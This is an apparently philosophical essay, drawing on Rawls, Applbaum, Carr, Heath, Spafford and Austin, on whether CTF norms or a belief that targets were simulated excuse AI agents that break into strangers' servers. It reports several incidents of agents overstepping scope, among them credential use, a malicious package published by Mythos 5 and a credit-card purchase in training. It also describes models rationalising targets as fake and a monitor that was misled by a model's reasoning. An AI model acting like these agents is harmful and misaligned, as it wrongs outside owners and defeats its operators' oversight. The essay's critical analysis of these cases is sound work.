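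This suggests a better version of the CTF defence. Attacking servers is a move in a CTF, and CTFs are worthwhile because they train defenders and show developers what their models can do. An agent therefore wouldn't have to justify each probe, just as a boxer doesn't have to justify each punch.

But Rawls's account covers only the moves that a practice defines. He notes that people can throw a ball or swing a bat without a game, but can steal a base only in baseball. Capturing a flag is like stealing a base, because it needs a contest. Logging in to a company's server with someone else's password is more like swinging a bat, because people also do it outside contests, and it remains the same act when a player does it. The rules of the contest therefore can't justify it to the company, just as the rules of baseball can't justify a batter hitting a passer-by.

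Rawls also accepts that citing the rules of a practice doesn't answer someone who challenges the practice itself. A third party whose server an agent has entered wants to know why a contest should have a rule that exposes their server to attack. Only an argument for the rule could answer that, and showing that the agent followed it would not.

Rawls's essay suggests testing such a rule by asking how it would work as an institution. Utilitarians judge acts or institutions by how much good they do, and a critic had objected that they would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if it deterred enough crime. Rawls replies by imagining "telishment", an institution in which officials may condemn innocent people whenever they think society will benefit. It would be hard to check whether the officials were acting within their powers, and nobody could be sure whether a convicted person was guilty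 or whether they would be next. Rawls concludes that a utilitarian could hardly justify it.

Rawls was writing about punishment and promises, but a contest that let players attack any server in the world would have similar problems. A server's owner couldn't tell the players from thieves and would have to respond as if they were thieves. Real thieves could claim to be playing. Anyone can organise a CTF, so anyone could gain the power to expose strangers to attack. The players would gain little, because organisers can already build targets for them to practise on.

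### Whether a role can license harm

An agent told to think like an attacker is playing a role as well as a game. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, examines claims by lawyers, politicians and business managers that their roles allow them to harm people. He concludes that institutions and roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. One of his main examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for Louis XVI, then executed him, and went on to execute the members of each faction that lost power in the Revolution. Sanson did his job well throughout, but that does not show that the role was good.

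Applbaum sets out six pairs of easily confused claims. In each pair, one claim may be true but justifies little, while the other would justify a great deal but is false. His examples concern politicians who smear their opponents, but five of the pairs also fit an agent that probes a stranger's server.

| Applbaum's pair | What may be true | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation and consent | Owners expect strangers to probe their servers | Owners consent to it |
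| Rules of the game and fair play | The contest's rules allow the probe | Fairness makes the probe morally permissible |
| Net benefit and Pareto superiority | Probing does more good than harm overall | Some people gain and nobody is worse off |
| No difference and self-defeat | If this agent does not use an exposed password, another will | If this agent holds back, another will do something worse |
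| Role obligation and moral obligation | The role of attacker calls for the probe | Morality requires the agent to do what the role calls for |

An agent at Hugging Face came close to making the "no difference" claim when it cited its peers' ongoing attacks as a reason to continue.

Applbaum also rejects the idea that a role changes what an act is. A lawyer who deliberately makes a jury believe something false may call it zealous advocacy, but has still deceived the jury. An agent that uses a stranger's password to get a flag is solving a challenge, but it is also reading someone's private data without permission. The owner can object to that intrusion even though the agent is also solving a challenge.

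Working for someone else doesn't justify the agent's acts either. Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat and poison one another for their own gain. In a second country, Roland, they do the same things, but each acts as a faithful trustee for another citizen and feels virtuous about it. The victims are just as badly off. Applbaum writes that "a promise to wrong another has no moral force", so an operator who has no right to enter a server can't create that right by telling an agent to enter it.

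The argument Applbaum finds most promising rests on fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share. Philosophers normally use it to explain duties, but he asks whether it can also create permissions. For instance, someone who willingly gains from a game's rough tactics might have no complaint when a rival uses them.

A defender could try to extend this to bystanders by arguing that companies benefit from security staff who learned their trade in CTFs, and so perhaps owe the players some tolerance. But most of that benefit reaches companies whether or not they want it, and those that hire former players pay them a salary. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* compares the principle to consent because both create special duties and rights between people who have dealt with one another, but the owner of a third-party server has had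 no dealings with the contest.

### Business as poker

The closest parallel to the CTF defence is Albert Carr's argument that business has the ethics of a game, which he made in a 1968 Harvard Business Review article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?". In passages that Lee (2006) collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr compares a business bluff to a bluff in poker, which "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer". He adds, "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches."

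Carr also thought that businesspeople who refused to play this way put themselves at a serious disadvantage, according to an outline of his article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*. An agent faces the same pressure if it gets no points for stopping at the edge of its scope. That explains why it might continue past that edge, but people often have to accept a disadvantage to avoid wronging someone.

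*Business and Game-Playing* argues that Carr's analogy between business and games is weaker than he supposed. Poker players choose to play and can leave, but an employee who needs a job or a patient buying a drug may have little choice. The Theology of Work Project suggests that bluffing seems acceptable because people assume everyone knows it may happen. That is true at a poker table but less clear for a customer who has not learned the customs of the trade.

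The CTF defence is weaker still, because the owner of a third-party server usually doesn't know that there is a game, while Carr's customer at least knows that a sale is taking place. Poker rules let a player bluff the other players, even friends, but not people outside the game, such as the waiter.

Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, defends a more careful version of Carr's idea. He thinks competition does release people from parts of ordinary morality, but only through "highly specific exemptions". To explain why, he starts from the fact that competition is often bad for the competitors. Runners would save a lot of effort if they all agreed not to train, and shops would make more money if they all agreed not to cut prices. Societies encourage them to compete anyway because other people benefit, such as a race's spectators or a shop's customers.

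This gives another reason to protect bystanders, one that does not depend on consent. If a competition is justified by its benefits to outsiders, players undermine that justification when they compete in ways that harm outsiders. Heath describes a 1994 epidemic of lead poisoning in Hungary, caused by paprika manufacturers adding ground-up old paint to improve the colour. Other manufacturers had to do the same to keep up. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server for a flag similarly harms the public that the contest should help.

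Heath's account does not fit CTFs in every respect. His ideal of sportsmanship rules out "gaming", or using tactics that the rules fail to prohibit but that nobody intended to allow. CTF players often admire such tactics. But Heath also expects a good sport to be an adversary only within the game, and to help an opponent up when the whistle blows. CTF players can disagree with him about gaming and still accept that limit.

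Other philosophers think Heath concedes too much to competition. In *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, Baily (2024) denies that competitors have a separate morality and argues that everyday norms can account for what they do. The disagreement makes little difference to a bystander, because Heath's exemptions apply only within the competition and Baily recognises no special exemption that an agent could extend to people outside it.

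### The hacker ethic and Spafford's replies

Other defences of uninvited probing do not depend on a game. The best-known source for them is the hacker ethic, which the journalist Steven Levy described in his 1984 book *Hackers*. Its principles include unlimited access to computers, free information and mistrust of authority. *Hacker Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that few laws or policies governed what people could do in the early days of computing. Many of the programmers Levy wrote about shared a few machines, so their ethic, like CTF custom, began as an understanding among insiders.

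Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, responded to common defences of computer break-ins after the Morris worm of 1988. *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (Spafford, 1990) asks whether an act would seem sensible and proper if everyone did it. He says this test judges the act rather than its results, which nobody can fully foresee. The test does depend on results, since he often objects that widespread break-ins would be disastrous, but it rules out the argument that one small exception does no harm.

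One common defence is that the system was open to anyone. Online, owners mostly show who is welcome by setting access controls, so a server that lets everybody in looks more like a shop than a private home.

Spafford replies that most intruders would never walk down a street trying every door, yet they think nothing of repeatedly guessing passwords. He adds that poor locks do not justify a burglary. Many owners can't repair their own systems or afford to hire someone who can, so a weak lock may show only what the owner could manage. The defence still works for an ordinary public page that visitors can open without getting past anything, but there it rests on how people use the web and applies to everyone, not just CTF players.

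Another defence is that nothing was damaged. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and an owner who never notices the access loses no time dealing with it. This argument is stronger than it may seem, because the organisations in several of the 2026 incidents had noticed nothing.

Spafford answers that intruders can't know how everything on a strange system works, so they may break something by accident. An owner who discovers a break-in has to check the whole system, because a thief would also claim to be "just looking". If nobody ever discovers the intrusion, the better reply is that some wrongs don't require damage. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's diary and puts it back has still wronged the stranger.

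Intruders also say they do owners a favour by revealing flaws, because a report may sit unread for months while a break-in gets attention. People said this of Robert Morris, who released the worm, and his lawyers argued at his trial that its benefits should spare him punishment. Spafford points out that people already listened to Morris. A month before releasing the worm, he had reported a flaw in a file-transfer program, and an official fix was available within weeks. Cleaning up after the worm took many decades of combined working time. Spafford compares the argument to setting fire to a shopping centre to draw attention to a fire hazard in one of its shops.

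Spafford may be too confident that owners listen, and an owner who had ignored several clear warnings would be a harder case for him. But the defence requires the intruder to tell the owner about the flaw, which the agents at Hugging Face never did.

The claim that information should be free is most persuasive for software and scientific knowledge, which many people can use at once and which improve when shared. Spafford objects that if nobody may control information, then bank balances and medical records are open to anyone. He also argues that anyone could alter them, but this does not follow, because a library can let everyone read a book without letting them rewrite it. His point about privacy is still enough to show that the claim does not justify entering every system.

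CTF players are in a poor position to use the defence that all information should be free, because a player who really believed it would have to publish flags. A flag is worth points only while it is secret, and contest organisers punish teams that share flags.

Some intruders used to defend their break-ins by saying they were only using idle machines. This argument is relevant again because agents in the July intrusion used strangers' computing resources. Spafford replies that owners keep spare capacity for sudden demand, and that nobody may drive off in his car just because it is parked.

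Others said they broke in to learn. Spafford thought break-ins had almost nothing to do with computer education, and compared them to stealing cars to study mechanical engineering. That now looks too strong, because universities teach security through attack exercises. But CTFs are the best reply to the learner's defence, because they let students practise breaking in without attacking a stranger's system.

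### Light probing that people tolerate

A port scan is much milder than using a stolen password. Anyone who runs a public server can expect strangers to scan it. Someone defending the scan could therefore argue that an owner who connects a server to the internet tacitly consents to light probing.

Applbaum's distinction between expectation and consent is the main obstacle to justifying such acts by the norms of the game. Heath quotes his example of a used-car buyer who fully expects the dealer to lie about the car's defects. The buyer has not agreed to be lied to, and the dealer has no right to do it. Applbaum says this is especially clear when people have poor alternatives to taking part. A company that dislikes scans is in that position, because it can hardly stay off the internet.

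Silence is better evidence of consent when a person knows that others will take it as consent and can easily object. A scanner who gives a name, explains the purpose and stops on request comes closer to meeting those conditions. Publishing a website is clearer evidence still, because the owner normally wants people to visit. An agent that scans thousands of addresses without identifying itself gives their owners no practical way to refuse.

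Light probing can be permissible without consent, however. People don't need a shopkeeper's agreement to notice that the lights are on. A scan may be similar if it takes almost nothing from the owner, reveals only information the machine makes public and isn't preparation for a break-in. The purpose matters because a burglar who studies the shop's windows has already begun to do something wrong. Anthropic's research model scanned outside systems and then broke into one, so its scans would be hard to defend as idle curiosity.

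The number of scanners matters too. A custom that developed when people scanned occasionally may not suit tens of thousands of agents that each work for hours. Spafford's question about what would happen if everyone did it becomes practical when one company can launch that many copies of an agent in a day.

Light probing, when it is permissible, is permissible because it burdens the owner very little or because the owner has made something public. It would be equally permissible for a student, an insurer or a curious person. Playing a CTF doesn't change whether it is permissible, though a player looking for a way to the flag is more likely to go further.

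### When nobody can ask the owner

Even Spafford thinks breaking in may be right if doctors urgently need records from a computer to save a patient and can't find anyone authorised to use it. In his paper's abstract, he calls break-ins ethical in such extreme situations, but in the main text he says the break-in is still unethical, though it prevents a greater wrong.

The second version explains more, because if the owner still has a claim, the doctors should do no more than they need to, tell the owner afterwards and put right any damage. Applbaum offers a way to judge such cases by asking whether an act could be justified to each person it burdens. A reasonable owner would find it hard to object to a break-in that saved a life, even if it caused a day's extra work.

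Some security research might meet this standard. Suppose the maker of a medical device has gone out of business, its server still controls devices in patients' homes, and there are signs that someone is tampering with the server. A researcher who has tried to reach whoever now runs the server, and can't learn enough by testing their own device, might be justified in checking it. The justification depends on the danger to patients and the lack of a less intrusive method. A general benefit to internet security would not be enough, since that reasoning could justify almost any intrusion.

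Capturing a flag is a much weaker reason. An agent that fails to find one loses some points, and its developer loses one measurement. A reasonable stranger would not accept a break-in to avoid those losses. Calling the exercise safety research doesn't change this, because the developer can build another target.

It also matters why nobody can ask the owner. Hugging Face was a working company that people at OpenAI could have contacted in minutes. If an agent has no way to send a message, or doesn't look for one, that is a limit of the agent or its environment and isn't evidence about the owner. The operator should then have the agent stop rather than treat the owner as unreachable.

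### Contest infrastructure that is open to attack

Some organisers invite attacks on contest infrastructure, as Google does with its contest software, and some used to reward teams for hacking the scoreboard. The numbered argument holds in these cases because the system's owner has accepted the norms under which the player attacks it.

CTF norms can fill gaps in the permission an organiser gives. If an organiser announces that the scoreboard is "fair game" without listing every permitted act, players who know the custom will probably understand that they may find a flaw and demonstrate it, but not delete every other team's points. Outsiders don't share the custom and have made no such agreement, so the norms can't be used to infer their permission.

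Even if organisers invite teams to attack the scoreboard, a successful attack is not necessarily a win. The Philosophers' Magazine discusses the football match in which Thierry Henry's handball helped France beat Ireland and keep them out of the World Cup. France still won despite the cheating, but no team could win by shooting the referee and carrying the ball over the line. If the organisers allowed attacks on an open scoreboard, a team that takes it over and puts itself in first place has wronged nobody, but it hasn't solved the puzzles.

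An AI developer's evaluation differs from a contest because the developer wants an accurate measurement, which an agent destroys by rewriting its score. So without an invitation to hack the scoreboard, an agent has little reason to assume that its developer follows the old custom of rewarding such hacks. OpenAI's strict instructions for ExploitGym were plain evidence that OpenAI didn't follow it.

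An organiser can permit only what it has the right to permit, so even a clear invitation does not cover a cloud company that hosts the scoreboard. The scoreboard may also hold the players' email addresses and passwords. Players who agreed to attacks on their game machines have not necessarily agreed to let a rival read their email.

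## Whether believing the target was simulated excuses the act

An agent that reasonably mistakes a stranger's server for part of its exercise has an excuse for probing it, but it still wrongs the owner. How good the excuse is depends on how the agent reached its belief and how much harm it risked if the belief was false. When a mistake could cause serious harm, even an agent that is 99% sure should ask first or leave the system alone.

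### Justification and excuse

The philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) distinguished justifications from excuses as answers to an accusation. A person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad. A person who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. For example, someone who drops a tea tray to head off an emotional scene has a justification, while someone who drops it because of a wasp has an excuse. Baron points out in *Excuses, Excuses* that both clear a person of blame, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that people have found it hard to agree on exactly how they differ.

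An agent that appeals to CTF norms is trying to justify its probe. If the probe were justified, the server's owner would have no grounds for complaint. An agent that says it thought the server was fake is only offering an excuse, because the owner never agreed to the probe. Even if the excuse holds, the owner can still object and expect an apology and repairs.

In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin imagines two people whose donkeys graze in the same field. One sets out to shoot his own donkey and kills his neighbour's. Most people would call it a mistake if he picked out the wrong animal, and an accident if he aimed at the right one but the donkeys moved as he fired. Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake of this kind when it mistook a real company for the fictional one with the same name. The harm from Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was closer to an accident, because the model was targeting an invented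 company's staff and 15 other systems ran the package. But the model had published it where anyone could install it, so calling the harm an accident hardly excuses it.

Austin also warns that "few excuses get us out of it completely". Someone who breaks a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. Carelessness excuses less as the stakes rise. In an example of Austin's that Prospect recounts, a person can plead inadvertence for stepping on a snail but not on a baby.

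### When a mistake is reasonable

Criminal courts treat some mistakes as excuses, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains in a chapter of *Determinism and Freedom*, and a trial may examine what the accused knew, believed or foresaw. A moral judgement must also consider whether the person had good grounds for the belief. Suppose an armourer tells an actor that a gun holds blanks, and the actor fires it on set. If it held a live round, he has a good excuse. His excuse is weaker if he saw the live round, and weaker still if he explained it away because he wanted to finish the scene.

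Like an armourer who tells an actor that a gun is safe, Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In July, Anthropic called Claude's belief in this "arguably" reasonable. That is fair for the early part of each run, when Claude had no reason to doubt what it had been told.

The belief that the target was simulated became harder to defend as the runs went on. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from its run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly read only about 1% of them that way.

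This gap probably overstates the model's bias, because the fresh copies did not know that someone had described the environment as a simulation. Realistic details also prove little by themselves, because evidence that is equally likely in a simulation and on the real internet shouldn't change an agent's estimate.

But Mythos 5's estimate did change. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none of its answers did, although most of what it had found in the meantime looked real. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely step in a CTF.

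Anthropic's internal research model has a somewhat better excuse, because it tried to find out whether the internet was real. After its target disappeared, it spent about 50,000 tokens running tests and thinking about the results. It wrongly concluded that the internet wasn't real, as it did in 75% of replays, and it had read the evidence selectively. But when Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it always conceded some bias.

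The belief must also be sincere to excuse the act, and sincerity is hard to establish for a model. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where the model had called its surroundings simulated, the tools produced text describing them as real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tools can make things up, and it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Even a sincere belief can be unreasonable, as when a person talks themselves into it because it is convenient.

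### Agents that know the system is real

An agent that has recognised a system as real can't excuse itself by saying it thought the system was simulated. Some of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that the company was out of scope, and the reasons they gave for continuing don't show any factual mistake.

Opus 4.7 is a harder case. In replays of its attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it usually thought it had permission. Anthropic asked it to divide its confidence among three possibilities. On average, it gave 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

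An agent could be reasonably mistaken about whether the company had made such an arrangement, because that is a question of fact. If the organisers had supplied a forged letter of consent, for instance, the agent would have a good excuse. Opus 4.7 relied on the shared name and on its ability to reach the site from its machine, but anyone on the internet could reach the site.

The model also claimed that taking part in a CTF was itself authorisation. This was a mistake about who can give permission, not about the facts, and it is a poor excuse because the model could recognise the mistake when Anthropic questioned it.

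### Deciding under uncertainty

Suppose an agent reaches a system that might belong to a stranger. Let q be the probability that the system is real and its owner has not consented. Let B be the benefit of probing it if it is part of the exercise, H the harm if it is not, and c the loss from asking.

If the agent probes without asking, it gains B with probability 1 − q and causes H with probability q. The expected value of probing is therefore:

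(1 − q)B − qH

If the agent asks first and gets a reliable answer, it probes only when the system is part of the exercise. It pays c whatever the answer is, so the expected value of asking is:

(1 − q)B − c

Asking is better than probing by qH − c, so the agent should ask rather than probe whenever c is less than qH. B doesn't affect this comparison because an agent that asks still gets the benefit if the system is part of the exercise. Leaving the system alone is worth 0, so asking is better than leaving it alone whenever c is less than (1 − q)B.

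The table uses illustrative values of B = 1, H = 1000 and c = 0.1. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real intrusion.

| Probability that the system is a stranger's (q) | Probing | Abstaining | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1% | −9.01 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 5% | −49.05 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 25% | −249.25 | 0 | 0.65 |

With these numbers, an agent that can't ask should probe only if q is below about 0.1%, and an agent that can ask should probe without asking only if q is below 0.01%. An agent can therefore have good reason to believe the target is simulated and still not be certain enough to act on that belief.

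The models' own estimates were far above those limits. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real third-party infrastructure at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Probing is a bad choice at either figure. The model also pointed out that its next step was only to register a throwaway account. The account's only purpose was to publish a malicious package, so the model should have counted the harm the package could do. If it counted only the registration, and that could do a harm of 10, probing and asking would be equally good at 1%.

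At Opus 4.7's average estimate of 25%, probing is hard to defend even if H is much smaller, because leaving the system alone is better whenever the harm is more than three times the benefit.

The person who replies may also be wrong. If they would approve probing a stranger's system with probability e, asking is worth (1 − q)B − qeH − c. With q at 1%, an error rate of 5% reduces the value of asking to 0.39, and an error rate of 10% reduces it to −0.11, which is worse than leaving the system alone. Anthropic thought its tests were offline, so a busy employee might have made this mistake by assuring Claude that everything it could see was simulated. A question that names the system and explains why it looks real gives the person a reason to check.

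### Objections from both sides

One objection is that consent is a right, but the calculation treats its absence as a harm to be weighed against the benefit. By that calculation, if B were a million, an agent with nobody to ask should probe even if it were 90% sure that the server belonged to a stranger. Someone who takes the owner's rights seriously would reject that result. The stranger bears the harm, and a large gain for the operator gives the stranger no reason to accept it.

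The objection is persuasive when an agent knows that the owner hasn't consented. It is less helpful when the agent doesn't know whether the system has an outside owner. A rule against any chance of violating someone's rights would forbid almost everything, including connecting to the assigned target, since the organiser might have mistyped the address. Defenders of rights therefore also need some limit on acceptable risk. They could set a maximum value of q that no benefit can raise, and weigh consequences only when q is below it. They would still agree that an agent should ask when it easily can, especially since asking inconveniences the operator and not an outside owner.

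The opposite objection is that an agent is useless if it keeps asking for approval. People who are asked every few minutes may also start approving requests without reading them, much as players in the campus contest seldom rejected a command.

But the agent needs to ask only when qH is greater than c, and for most actions it isn't. Downloading a well-known package from a public registry, for example, is very unlikely to wrong anyone. The agent should ask before it uses someone else's password, exploits a flaw or publishes code on a system that its instructions don't mention. One answer can also cover many runs, as it could have when Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs.

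Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human messages. An agent in that position should leave the system alone unless it is almost certain. It can keep working on its assigned target or end the task.

### Whether an agent can be blamed

*A Plea for Excuses* separates two things that people mean by blame. They may disapprove of what someone did, or they may hold that person responsible for something that was clearly bad. People can disapprove of an agent's break-in without deciding whether software can be responsible for anything, so it can make sense to consider an agent's excuses even if the agent can't be held responsible.

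The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the underlying problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it. The makers and users of a learning machine lose some of that control because its behaviour comes from its experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

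Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in a 2007 paper, "Killer Robots". He imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned that it could choose its own targets, and neither is the commander, who did not choose this one. He argues that the weapon can't be blamed either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.

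Critics think the gap is smaller or doesn't exist. Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that Sparrow's kind of argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility takes several forms, including having to explain an act and having to answer for its consequences, and that new technology leaves no special gap between them.

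Himmelreich's reply fits the 2026 incidents well. Developers could not predict each command their agents would run, but they decided what to connect the agents to, what to tell them, whether to watch them and how many to launch. *J L Austin on excuses* describes a man who digs a trench across a road to water his geraniums. He is responsible for any accident it causes, even if he didn't want or foresee one. An operator that launches an attacking agent with its filters off is in much the same position, at least if it hasn't checked that the agent can't reach strangers' systems.

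There may be nobody to blame if an agent does something that no careful operator could have foreseen or prevented. The operator could still owe the system's owner an explanation and repairs, because it chose to run the agent for its own purposes. The owner wouldn't have to show that the operator was at fault.

Even if nobody can blame the agent, distinguishing a mistake from recklessness helps the operator decide what to fix. The agent needs better information if what it had was false, and different training if it explained away good information.

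### What operators owe when they train agents on fakes

Developers train agents largely in simulations, so an agent that assumes its surroundings are fake is usually right during training. Anthropic suspects that this may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card after reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

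Nobody lost any money, but a model that learns this habit in training may keep it afterwards. Firearms instructors tell trainees to treat every gun as loaded because a trainee will eventually be wrong about one. Developers could similarly teach agents to leave unlisted systems alone, even in a simulation. However, there is limited evidence that simulated training caused the break-ins. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and this kind of excuse became less common as training went on.

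There is better evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic built tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

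So the objection that constant questions make an agent useless had already influenced a real product. Anthropic doesn't say how much penalising questions contributed to the model's behaviour, but a developer that penalises questions has less reason to expect an agent to ask one at the edge of its scope.

Operators also owe their agents accurate instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the test and the agent can reach the internet, the first wording still forbids it, while the second is false and gives the agent a reason to think that the real internet is fake.

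Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its own production training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

An operator shouldn't accept an agent's claim that its target is simulated while the agent is still acting. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors, which reviews records after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.
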